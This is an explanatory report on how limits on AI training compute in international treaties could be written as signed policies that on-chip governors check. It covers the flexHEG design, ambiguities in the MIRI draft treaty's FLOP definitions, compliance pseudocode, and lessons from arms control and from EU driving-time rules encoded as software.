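# Encoding treaty limits as machine-checkable policies for AI chips

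## What does it mean for an AI chip to check a treaty limit?

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic behind modern artificial intelligence; the best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers train a large model by running thousands of these chips together. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree on limits to such training, and that the chips themselves check whether a computation stays within them. A small trusted processor in or beside the AI chip would hold the agreed rules and measure what the chip does. It would permit the computation, refuse it, or certify that it complied. No treaty is known to use such a system today, but there are designs for one and commercial security features that could serve as parts.

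The proposals address a lack of trust between rival states. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares AI with nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors at a nuclear site can measure how enriched the uranium is, and a weapon needs much higher enrichment than a power station. Computation leaves no such physical trace, so an inspector in a data centre would struggle to tell a permitted job from a forbidden one. The check has to happen while the computation runs, and a rival state needs grounds to believe the result.

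### What the limit counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have fractional parts. Total FLOP measures how much computation went into a model, while FLOP/s, the number of steps per second, measures how fast the hardware works. A cluster running at a steady 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

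A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule bans, licenses or monitors an activity. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that lawmakers like to regulate computation because large training runs need visible infrastructure, states can restrict access to the chips, and a limit can be written as a number of FLOP. That number is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are much harder to measure.

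### One limit, from text to verdict

Suppose a group of states agrees not to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP unless a joint panel approves. No chip can evaluate the negotiated text of that agreement yet.

The negotiators first need definitions. Ansari's survey of the literature turns up several that remain contested. Somebody has to decide whether later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) adds to the original total, which operations count in a model that uses only some of its parts at a time, and when a repeatedly revised prototype becomes a new model. With those points settled, the clause can become a formal rule. Let $F$ be the FLOP already on record behind a model and $f$ the FLOP that the next job would add. The rule permits the job if

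$$F + f \le 10^{25}$$

or if a valid approval from the panel accompanies it.

Programmers write this rule as code and compile it into instructions that the trusted processor can run. The code and its parameters (the threshold, an expiry date, the keys of those entitled to approve) make up the policy. The signing states add their cryptographic signatures to the policy, and chip owners install it. During a training run, the trusted processor on each device measures that device's share of the work. Because a large run spreads over thousands of chips, the processors exchange authenticated messages to add up their counts. The code then applies the rule to the total and returns a verdict of permitted, refused or certified compliant.

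Later steps in this chain don't correct an early error. If the definitions leave out fine-tuning, the limit the chip applies will too, even if the code is flawless and the hardware is unbreakable.

### The parts of the system

The best-developed design is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the design's trusted processor the guarantee processor, but this report uses the general term on-chip governor. The processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and has access to all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, as well as some of the chip's internal state. The design is open source so that every country can inspect it.

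A secure enclosure surrounds the governor, the AI chip and its memory. If someone tries to open it, a detection system wipes the secret keys inside, and the device can no longer sign anything. Petrie and colleagues keep the detection system separate from the governor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Two standard cryptographic tools, a hash function and a digital signature, protect the policy. The hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. The signature ties that string to a secret key. Only the key's holder can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A governor that stores the signing states' public keys can therefore reject a policy that those states never approved or that somebody altered in transit.

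Secure boot applies the same check when the device starts. Code fixed in the hardware verifies the signature on the firmware, the low-level software that operates the device, before the firmware runs. An old policy still has valid signatures, so signature checks alone would not stop an owner from reinstalling last year's looser rules. Rollback protection prevents this, typically with a version counter in the hardware that can only go up.

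An operating licence is a signed permission with an expiry date. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal performance until it receives a new licence.

Attestation is a device's signed report about itself, for instance on which firmware it is running or how many FLOP a job used. The signing key stays inside the enclosure, so a foreign verifier can trust the report only as much as it trusts the enclosure to resist tampering. The report need not reveal much. For example, Petrie and colleagues describe a claim that keeps the actual figure private and shows only that training a model used less than some number of FLOP.

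### Certifying, blocking and switching off

A policy can certify compliant jobs or block forbidden ones. Under a certification policy, the owner can run any job, but the governor signs a statement of compliance only for jobs that met the rule. A state that broke the limit would have no certificate to show, and the other parties would have to decide how to respond. Under a blocking policy, the governor does not pass on the instructions for a forbidden computation, so the computation does not run on that device.

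*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that launched the design, gives the argument for blocking, which is that a penalty is no use to anyone after a bad enough AI catastrophe. The main argument against blocking is political. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues themselves came to think fully automatic compliance checking on the device "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see it as a violation of sovereignty. Bugs can also do more harm in a blocking policy, where they can halt a country's legitimate computing, than in a certifying policy, where they produce a missing or false certificate that people can investigate.

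Blocking by a fixed ruleset also differs from discretionary shut-off because the owner can read the code and work out beforehand what it will refuse. Under discretionary shut-off, an authority decides each time whether to renew a licence, and it can refuse for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Ansari considers the political case for remote disablement speculative because the power to disable chips would give the few chip-producing states, above all the United States, leverage over everyone else.

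In practice the two overlap more than their labels suggest. Petrie and colleagues propose that each governor block its chip unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop every chip by not signing. An earlier interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), describes two safeguards. At least k of n authorised parties must sign each update, and chips could always return to a permanently approved baseline ruleset, perhaps one that only caps the size of a cluster. Any rollback protection would need an exception for that baseline.

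### From the 2024 memo to the 2026 taxonomies

The idea is recent. The August 2024 memo required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check without destroying the device, and that the rules could be changed without changing the hardware. Its options for making a chip permanently disable itself included nanothermite, an incendiary material, and it aimed for "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It also said that checking on the chip would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections.

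The interim report followed later that month, and in April 2025 the same four researchers published a three-part series: an overview, a study of the technical options and a study of governance uses. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the series. In the interim report's design, an attempt to tamper with the chip would wipe its secrets and permanently disable it, but the 2025 overview makes the permanent damage optional. The newer design puts verification first and lets the parties add enforcement.

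Two surveys in 2026 then compared the design with its alternatives, and neither supports the memo's hope of doing without inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, classified the measures in eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the eight include on-chip verification, and seven include on-site inspectors. According to their analysis, the governor is also not enough to support an agreement alone, because it covers only the chips that have one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to be able to monitor declared facilities and track new chips, but expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

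### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Most measures that a single government can apply at home, such as cloud providers' records and access controls, already exist. Of the measures that matter most for a multilateral treaty, the conventional ones are ready, but almost none of those involving the chip are.

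| Mechanism | What it does | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Currently deployable |
| Supply-chain controls | States monitor chip factories and restrict their equipment | Currently deployable; near-term for full production control |
| On-chip FLOP metering | Hardware counts a chip's operations | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | The developer logs snapshots of a run and a verifier replays samples | Requires R&D |
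| FlexHEG claims | The governor signs statements about a computation | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Circuits halt the chip when its authorisation runs out | Requires R&D |
| Multiparty control | A training run starts only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Metering is an example of the middle rating, and each of the three ways to build it has drawbacks. The cheapest would be to adapt the H100's existing counters for FLOP, memory accesses and power. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined adversary. The second is to scatter small licence-checking circuits across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would take up half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari doubts that circuits so small leave room for proper defences against physical attack.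 The third, flexHEG, puts the protection in one hardened enclosure. That is easier to defend, but it makes the governor a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through it would slow the chip.

According to the taxonomy, hardware rules are practical only while a handful of companies make all the advanced chips, since a few governments can then require changes to the designs. Ansari expects that leverage to erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and about 2036 on optimistic ones. Estimates put development at 18 months to four years, with a further four years for the new chips to spread widely. On those figures, work begun in spring 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034, just before the pessimistic date at best and two years after it at worst. These dates deserve some caution because the ratings are one author's reading of published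 work, with no formal survey of experts, and the two closing years are scenarios. The rough timescale seems sound, though, and it suggests that a treaty concluded in the early 2030s could not count on governors unless the engineering starts well before then.

### What exists in late 2026

Prototypes lag behind the memo's schedule. In August 2024 the interim report described a proof of concept in progress. It used off-the-shelf parts, cost under $5,000 a unit, and was not meant to meet the full security requirements. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack.

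Commercial chips have some of the components. The H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, verifies signed firmware at start-up and produces attestation reports. But Nvidia designed these features to keep cloud customers' data separate, and RAND's analysts found that they do not protect the GPU's operation from someone with physical access to it. Treaty verifiers have to assume such access, because the state under suspicion owns the building that houses the chips.

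The nearest thing to a live deployment checks where chips are, not what they compute. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and infers from server data and signal delays whether they are at authorised sites.

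American law may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. The semiconductor industry's association called its mandates "potentially infeasible", while one of the bill's sponsors said Nvidia had privately told him they were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 may not require any check on the chip itself. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill lists periodic on-site audits as one of about four acceptable mechanisms and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. In November the bill was one of three chip-security measures under consideration for the annual defence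 act. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip bills for that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but Congress had yet to pass it.

No international agreement in force is known to rely on chips to check its limits, and Ansari says the proposals for one are either concepts or in early negotiation. Even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on developers' self-reported figures.

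## How does a treaty clause become a rule that a chip can evaluate?

At least one proposed AI treaty has full legal wording, with definitions and numbers, which gives programmers a text to start from when translating it into code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025. The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate verification. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and leave many details to annexes that nobody has written yet.

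Article II defines the terms and Article IV limits training. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model (post-training) above 10^23 FLOP. The coalition monitors runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs need neither approval nor monitoring.

These limits are stricter than those in similar proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten found one other plan with a ban at 10^25 FLOP and two with bans at 10^27. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would have forbidden it. Scher and colleagues chose a low number to leave a margin for better algorithms.

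The outline is inconsistent about whether runs in the monitored band need approval. The overview of the agreement requires it, but the notes on Article IV call for "reporting but not approval". A programmer would have to ask the negotiators which they intended, because the chip must wait for the technical body's signature under the first version but needs only proof that the developer filed a report under the second.

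### Which terms can a chip check?

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG series, lists what an on-chip governor could observe: the AI chip's memory, the instructions sent to the chip, network traffic, hardware counters (including FLOP counts) and power use. The governor would also need a reliable clock for any rule that involves time. Any other fact that a rule depends on must reach the governor in a signed statement from someone trusted under the treaty, or be left for human officials to assess.

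| Term in the draft | What a governor can measure | What needs a signed fact from outside | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Operations performed and their number format | A table for converting between formats | What "equivalent" means, settled once |
| Training run | Signs that a model's parameters are changing | The operator's declaration of the job | Whether several jobs form one run |
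| Post-training | Whether the starting model matches a registered one | The model's creation date and training record | Whether a heavily altered model is still the same model |
| H100-equivalent | Which type of chip it is attached to | The certified speed of that type | Whether unusual hardware counts as an AI chip |
| Covered chip cluster | Its own links and traffic | An inventory of chips in the building | Whether chips are "networked to perform workloads together" |
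| Approved techniques | Some features of the running code | The current list, and a finding that the job complies | Whether a variation on a listed method is a new method |

The H100-equivalent is the easiest of these to encode. It is the speed of one Nvidia H100, 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. A manufacturer could sign a rating for each chip type, and the governor could look it up. However, the draft also measures capacity as speed multiplied by bit length, which gives 15,824 TFLOP-bit/s for one H100. The combined speed of 16 H100s is the same number, 15,824 TFLOP/s, so code that dropped the units could be wrong by a factor of 16.

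The definition of a covered chip cluster, a group of chips large enough to need monitoring, is much harder to encode. Article II sets the threshold at more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Article V exempts groups with a capacity of less than 16 H100-equivalents. Neither provision covers a group with exactly 16, which is an ordinary case because two standard eight-chip servers add up to 16.

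A governor can at least check whether its own server meets the 25-gigabit test, but it can't determine who else has chips in the building. The draft gives three eight-chip servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster, and the definition doesn't require them to have the same owner. Three unrelated tenants of a commercial data centre might therefore operate a covered cluster without knowing it.

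Applying the wording about performing workloads together requires knowing the purpose of the traffic between sites. Suppose two sites in different cities train a model together and exchange their results every hour. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second link can carry that in about 19 minutes, so the sites could cooperate at a small fraction of the 25-gigabit limit. A nightly backup between two unrelated companies might produce similar traffic. If the traffic were encrypted, an inspector who measured only its volume could not tell the two cases apart and would have to ask what it was for.

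### When does a computation count as training?

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This covers initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and large searches over training settings. A governor with access to memory could compare a model's parameters at two moments to check whether they had changed. But it would first have to find the parameters, and a cheating operator could disguise them as other data.

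Indirect measurements identify ordinary workloads more reliably than disguised ones. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used built-in readings such as power draw and memory use to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the most challenging unfamiliar workloads. Another approach is to have the operator declare the work and then check for departures from the declaration. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did this for a single GPU by measuring its electrical current. Hidden training stood out clearly, provided that the reference recordings of permitted work were complete and genuine. If the operator secretly ran training during those recordings, the check could fail without raising an alarm.

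In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and a training step adjusts the model's parameters. Developers can run the generation on separate chips. A governor on one of those chips would measure ordinary inference (the running of a finished model), even though the output feeds a training run, and better sensors would not solve this problem. If the treaty counts generation towards the limit, those chips need a signed statement of which training run they serve.

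It is also unclear where one run ends and the next begins. A developer might try 40 combinations of settings at 3 × 10^22 FLOP each. Each trial is far below the ban's threshold, but together they total 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, a "large-scale" search that updates parameters is a training run, so the limit may apply to the total, but the definition includes no minimum size for "large-scale".

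The post-training limit has the same weakness. The definitions apply the 10^23 FLOP limit to each run, so read literally, they would let a developer carry out 20 successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on one model without exceeding it. It is also unclear which models the limit covers. The definition of post-training includes any training after a model's initial training, but the notes describe the 10^23 ban as "meant to apply" to models that predate the agreement. If a new model receives 5 × 10^23 FLOP of initial training and 2 × 10^23 of fine-tuning, the fine-tuning is illegal under the definition, but the whole project, at 7 × 10^23, is legal under the intention in the notes.

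To apply the limit for older models, the governor needs a model's creation date, which can't be measured from its parameters. The technical body could keep a signed register of older models, identified by their hashes. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, so a register of the largest is manageable. But an owner could change an old model's hash by altering a single number in it, then present the model as new and claim the limit of 10^24 instead of 10^23. One remedy is to make developers prove that a model is new by declaring the random seed that generated its initial parameters. The governor would then regenerate those parameters and check that they match.

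### How one number can be both legal and illegal

The draft's definition of FLOP is ambiguous, and some runs are lawful under one reading but not another. The FLOP count is the higher of the operations "equivalent" to FP16 and the total operations in the format used. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 operations in FP32, a format with 32 bits per number.

If one FP32 operation is equivalent to one FP16 operation, both counts are 6 × 10^23 and the run is below the ban. If equivalence depends on the number of bits, the count becomes

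$$6 \times 10^{23} \times \frac{32}{16} = 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

and the run is illegal. Equivalence could also mean equal time on the hardware. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 TFLOP/s for ordinary FP32 arithmetic, roughly a fifteenth of its FP16 speed. On that basis the same run amounts to almost 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

A lawyer would probably favour weighting by bits. If every operation counted as one whatever its format, the two counts would always agree and "whichever is higher" would have no effect. The draft also weights by bits when it measures chip capacity. Under that reading, the phrase closes a loophole. A run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations in the 8-bit format FP8 comes to only 0.75 × 10^24 in FP16 terms, but the higher raw count applies, so the run is still banned. A governor can't weigh such arguments, so the annex needs a conversion table that lists every format by name.

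### The clause as code

The pseudocode below shows one way to resolve these doubts. It weights operations by bits, applies the post-training limit only to models that predate the treaty, and adds up successive runs on the same model. The three limits are parameters because the draft lets the technical body change them.

```
BAN       = 1e24    # FLOP, new models
POST_BAN  = 1e23    # FLOP, models older than the treaty
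MONITORED = 1e22    # FLOP

check(job):
    kind = classify(job)              # measurements + declaration
    if kind == NOT_TRAINING:  return PERMITTED
    if kind == UNCLEAR:       return CANNOT_DETERMINE

    model = signed_record(job.starting_model)
    if model is missing:      return CANNOT_DETERMINE

    added = max(job.operations, fp16_equivalent(job))
    total = model.flop_so_far + added
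    limit = POST_BAN if model.predates_treaty else BAN

    if total > limit:
        if valid_exemption(job):  return PERMITTED
        return REFUSED
    if total > MONITORED and not signed_clearance(job):
        return CANNOT_DETERMINE
    return PERMITTED
```

For a model that predates the treaty, `flop_so_far` starts at zero on the day the treaty takes effect. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3 would be over its limit before any further training. Keeping that total correct across thousands of chips is a separate engineering problem. The exemption covers the draft's exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. The clearance is a signed finding that the developer has met the monitoring requirements and uses only techniques on the approved list.

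Most of the difficulty is inside the functions. The comparison with 10^24 takes one line, but `classify` requires solving an open research problem, and `valid_exemption` relies on a committee's decision about what is safe. The governor can verify the committee's signature but not the quality of its decision.

The governor must also run this check repeatedly, because it can't determine in advance how long a job will last. If it used only its own count, it would stop an oversized run at 10^24 FLOP, after the developer had used weeks of computing time and already had a model trained up to the limit. Asking the developer for the run's planned size at the start would catch honest mistakes earlier.

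### What should happen when the chip cannot determine the answer?

An ordinary if-statement has only two outcomes, so a programmer who used one would decide the uncertain cases by accident. If the rule has a third verdict for those cases, the negotiators have to choose a default.

If a chip may run jobs whose compliance is uncertain, a cheat's best strategy is to create uncertainty, for example by losing a model's record. Stopping those jobs instead means that a missing file can halt a hospital's computing, and that a rival who controls one of the signatures can cause trouble by withholding it. The draft leans towards stopping. Under Article VII, if the technical body decides that its methods can't give sufficient assurance about some hardware, the owner must power it off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that it stays off. However, officials make that decision about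 a facility after deliberation, while a governor that applied the same default to each job would make it automatically, perhaps thousands of times a day.

The draft does not restrict training below 10^22 FLOP, so a governor could let a job it cannot classify run until it reached that amount. This would spare small users but not large ones. At the chip speed the draft assumes, a busy inference service on 1,000 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in under three hours.

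Larger facilities could account for their computing afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, verifiers check it, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. On the same assumptions, a facility with 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If 1% of that is unexplained, it amounts to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ban's threshold, so the operator would have to explain more than 99.6% of its work.

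It would be easier to design the cluster so that fewer doubtful cases arise. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry the text that a finished model produces but not the much larger volume of data that distributed training exchanges. Article VII allows the technical body to impose such limits. These limits restrict only training across several groups, so each group's own capacity still matters.

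The best default also depends on how the policy uses its verdicts. Under a certification policy, an undetermined job only goes without its certificate until the operator produces the missing document. But one unresolved job would prevent the governors from signing a claim that a set of devices has always complied with a ruleset up to a certain date, an example given by Petrie and colleagues. The treaty therefore needs a procedure for clearing old cases. Under a blocking policy, a grace period followed by a reduction in speed seems safer than an immediate stop. When calculating the total, the cautious course is to count undetermined operations as training until the operator shows otherwise, because then nobody gains by hiding evidence.

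### Why a limit on speed supports a limit on totals

The draft leaves clusters of up to about 16 H100s unmonitored, so there its limit on total FLOP has no direct check. It relies on the cluster being slow. If $C$ is the total computation, $n$ the number of chips, $r$ the speed of each chip and $u$ the share of that speed that a real job achieves, the time needed is

$$T = \frac{C}{n \, r \, u}$$

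Scher and colleagues assume FP8 arithmetic at 50% utilisation. An H100 is about twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, so half its FP8 speed is 989 TFLOP/s, its full rated speed in FP16. Sixteen chips then perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. They need 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the draft's arithmetic is correct.

An owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule in a week but would need two years of continuous running to break the main ban. The paper calls the two-year run "somewhat impractical". It gives no figure for the post-training ban, but by the same formula, somebody with 16 chips and an openly released model could exceed that limit in 73 days. The speed limit therefore protects the post-training ban much less well.

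Other proposals leave more time. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in two 2025 proposals, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The times below are each total divided by the highest speed that needs no licence.

| Proposal | Highest speed without a licence or monitoring | Time to the regulated total | Time to the banned total |
|---|---|---|---|
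| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 7.3 days (10^22) | 2 years (10^24) |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | 116 days (10^25) | 32 years (10^27) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.2 years (10^25) | 317 years (10^27) |

The MIRI draft has the shortest times because its totals are so low. To give the same protection as the others, it would have to require monitoring of much smaller clusters, and the draft already says that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

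The speed limit also uses a different unit from the total. It measures capacity in FP16 or by bits, while the total counts every operation in full. Some newer chips perform 4-bit operations at four times their FP16 speed. Sixteen H100-equivalents of such chips, at 50% utilisation, would reach 10^24 counted operations in one year instead of two.

The larger weakness is that clusters can cooperate. If 100 permitted clusters worked together with no loss of efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. *The Closing Window* (2026) names distributed training as one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters, and suggests capping their memory as a possible response. The MIRI draft already has such a cap, because it counts any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory as a covered cluster. Common training methods need roughly 16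 bytes of memory per parameter, so a cluster at the cap could hold a model of about 80 billion parameters while training it. The cap therefore makes very large models harder to train in secret, but medium-sized ones still fit easily.

### How arms control made its limits countable

Arms-control negotiators had the same difficulty with quantities they could not measure exactly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Weapon designers couldn't predict the yield of a new device precisely, so the two governments recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

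A governor could also apply a tolerance, such as by warning at 10^24 FLOP and refusing only at 1.05 × 10^24. But it would need an exact margin, and developers would then plan their runs to use it. The 1974 understanding, by contrast, left "slight" and "unintended" vague, so officials had to judge each case. An accidental breach is also harder to excuse in computing than in nuclear testing, because a developer can stop a run at a chosen count, so a tolerance makes more sense for errors in the counters than for errors in planning.

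The test ban had a version of the "equivalent" problem too. Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, and the conversion from wave size to kilotons depends on the local rock. American analysts at first based their conversion on tests in Nevada, where the ground weakens the waves more than at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. This made Soviet tests look larger than they were and contributed to accusations of cheating. The two sides had agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons but not on how to convert seismic measurements into yields.

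START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, avoided much of this by counting something easier to see. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Nobody could continuously count the warheads inside every missile, so the treaty attributed a fixed number to each type. Every Soviet SS-18 missile counted as ten warheads, whatever it actually carried, and inspectors could check that selected missiles did not carry more than their attributed number. An AI treaty could similarly attribute to each unexplained chip-hour the most FLOP that the chip could have performed. This would overstate how much computation most honest operators had done, but both sides could calculate it from a chip inventory and the number of hours unexplained.

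Attribution rules also change what people build. Under START, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as a single warhead even if it could carry many bombs. The negotiators accepted this because slow bombers are less suited to a surprise attack than missiles. The draft's rule for FLOP would count an 8-bit operation the same as a more precise 16-bit one, so a developer close to the limit would have a reason to go back to 16-bit training, which takes more chip time and electricity.

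## How faithfully have laws been turned into code before?

National governments have been turning law into software for decades, mostly for taxes and benefits. Each agency or company usually does its own conversion, and the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) lists duplicated work and inconsistent implementations among the results. A movement called rules as code wants governments to publish an official version of their rules that computers can process. Since 2020, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand have explored some form of it.

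Some advocates of rules as code have modest aims. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter quoted by the research project COHUBICOL, suggests that it is "not really about automating legal decisions". A chip policy would automate the decision, so its code would have to do more than Waddington asks of it.

### The EU's driving limits and an unclear week

The closest working example of a treaty limit on computation is the EU's limit on how long lorry and coach drivers may drive. A tachograph, a sealed recorder in the vehicle, logs driving and rest, and software then checks the log for violations. The tachograph doesn't stop the lorry, so the system is more like a certification policy than a blocking one. As with a cap on total FLOP, the result of the check depends on what the device recorded earlier.

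Article 6.1 of the EU regulation allows nine hours of driving a day, which a driver may extend to ten hours twice a week. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, wrote this in a formal language, and the core took two lines. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the daily driving times in one week, in hours, the week is legal when

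$$d_i \le 10 \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad d_i > 9 \ \text{ for at most two of them.}$$

The formula takes a list of the driving times in one week, but the regulation doesn't always settle which ones to include. The legal week runs from 00:00 on Monday to 24:00 on Sunday. A "daily" driving time is the total driving between one daily rest and the next, so it can start on Sunday evening and end on Monday morning, and no rule assigns it to either week.

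Suppose a driver has two ten-hour days in the first week, a ten-hour drive across Sunday midnight, and one more ten-hour day in the second week. The driver has broken the law if the overnight drive counts towards the first week, which then has three extensions, but not if it counts towards the second, since each week then has two. Another overnight drive at the end of the second week would make the answer depend on the third week too. Guintchev and colleagues consider this the most serious problem with the article.

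Software makers have dealt with it in different ways. According to *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (2023), one program, *Police Controller*, lets the user fix the choice or have the program pick the allocation with the smallest fine. Other programs make other choices, so the same log could lead to a fine under one program and none under another. Picking the smallest fine seems fair to drivers, but it only works once the later weeks are on record, whereas a governor that blocked jobs would have to choose during the run. A compute treaty would face a similar boundary problem with any training run already under way when it took effect, which might count in full, in part or not at all.

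The regulation also has a problem with leap seconds. Tachographs use Coordinated Universal Time, to which timekeepers occasionally add a second to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) explains that they can also remove one, so a minute may have 59 or 61 seconds. If a Sunday lost its last second, it would end at 23:59:59, and the moment that closes the legal week would not exist. Under a literal reading, the week would continue to the end of the next Sunday and last 14 days, and the driver would get two extensions over those days instead of four. Guintchev and colleagues agree that this defeats the purpose of the law, but they argue that a programmer has no authority to make that judgment. Timekeepers have never removed a second, so the problem is theoretical for now.

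Other gaps affect ordinary drivers. A daily driving time starts at the end of a rest period, so a new driver who has not yet had a rest period has, on a literal reading, no daily driving time. A second EU regulation closes another gap by counting any single minute of rest between two minutes of driving as driving. A treaty annex could do the same for governors, for example by stating how to count a chip's activity between two measurements. Without such details, disputes end up in court, as they already have over the driving rules in Spain, France and Germany.

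### Do two coders write the same rules?

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, measured how much the code depends on who writes it. They asked three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on encoding laws, to encode the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The coders used a logic designed for rules with exceptions. It required them to first define terms, which are statements that can be true or false (such as "the purpose is research or study"), and then combine them into if-then rules.

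In the first week, the coders each spent up to seven and a half hours alone encoding four exceptions that permit "fair dealing" with copyrighted work. Depending on the pair of coders, 0%, 1.3% or 11.5% of their terms matched exactly, and none of their rules did. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on the key terms, then separately encoded three other sections. The average match was 58% for terms but only 1% for rules.

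*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a follow-up with two groups of four law students in Bangladesh. The researchers trained the students to build each term from a fixed sentence pattern, such as subject, predicate, object. The table gives the average agreement in both experiments. For the looser match, Witt and colleagues first tidied up naming, tense and rule structure, while the follow-up researchers paired entries with the same meaning.

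| Condition | Terms, exact | Terms, looser | Rules, exact | Rules, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, working alone | 4.3% | 39.6% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Three coders, key terms agreed first | 57.6% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| Two trained groups, working alone | 46.8% | 58.2% | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| Two trained groups, monitored | 88.9% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 97.3% |

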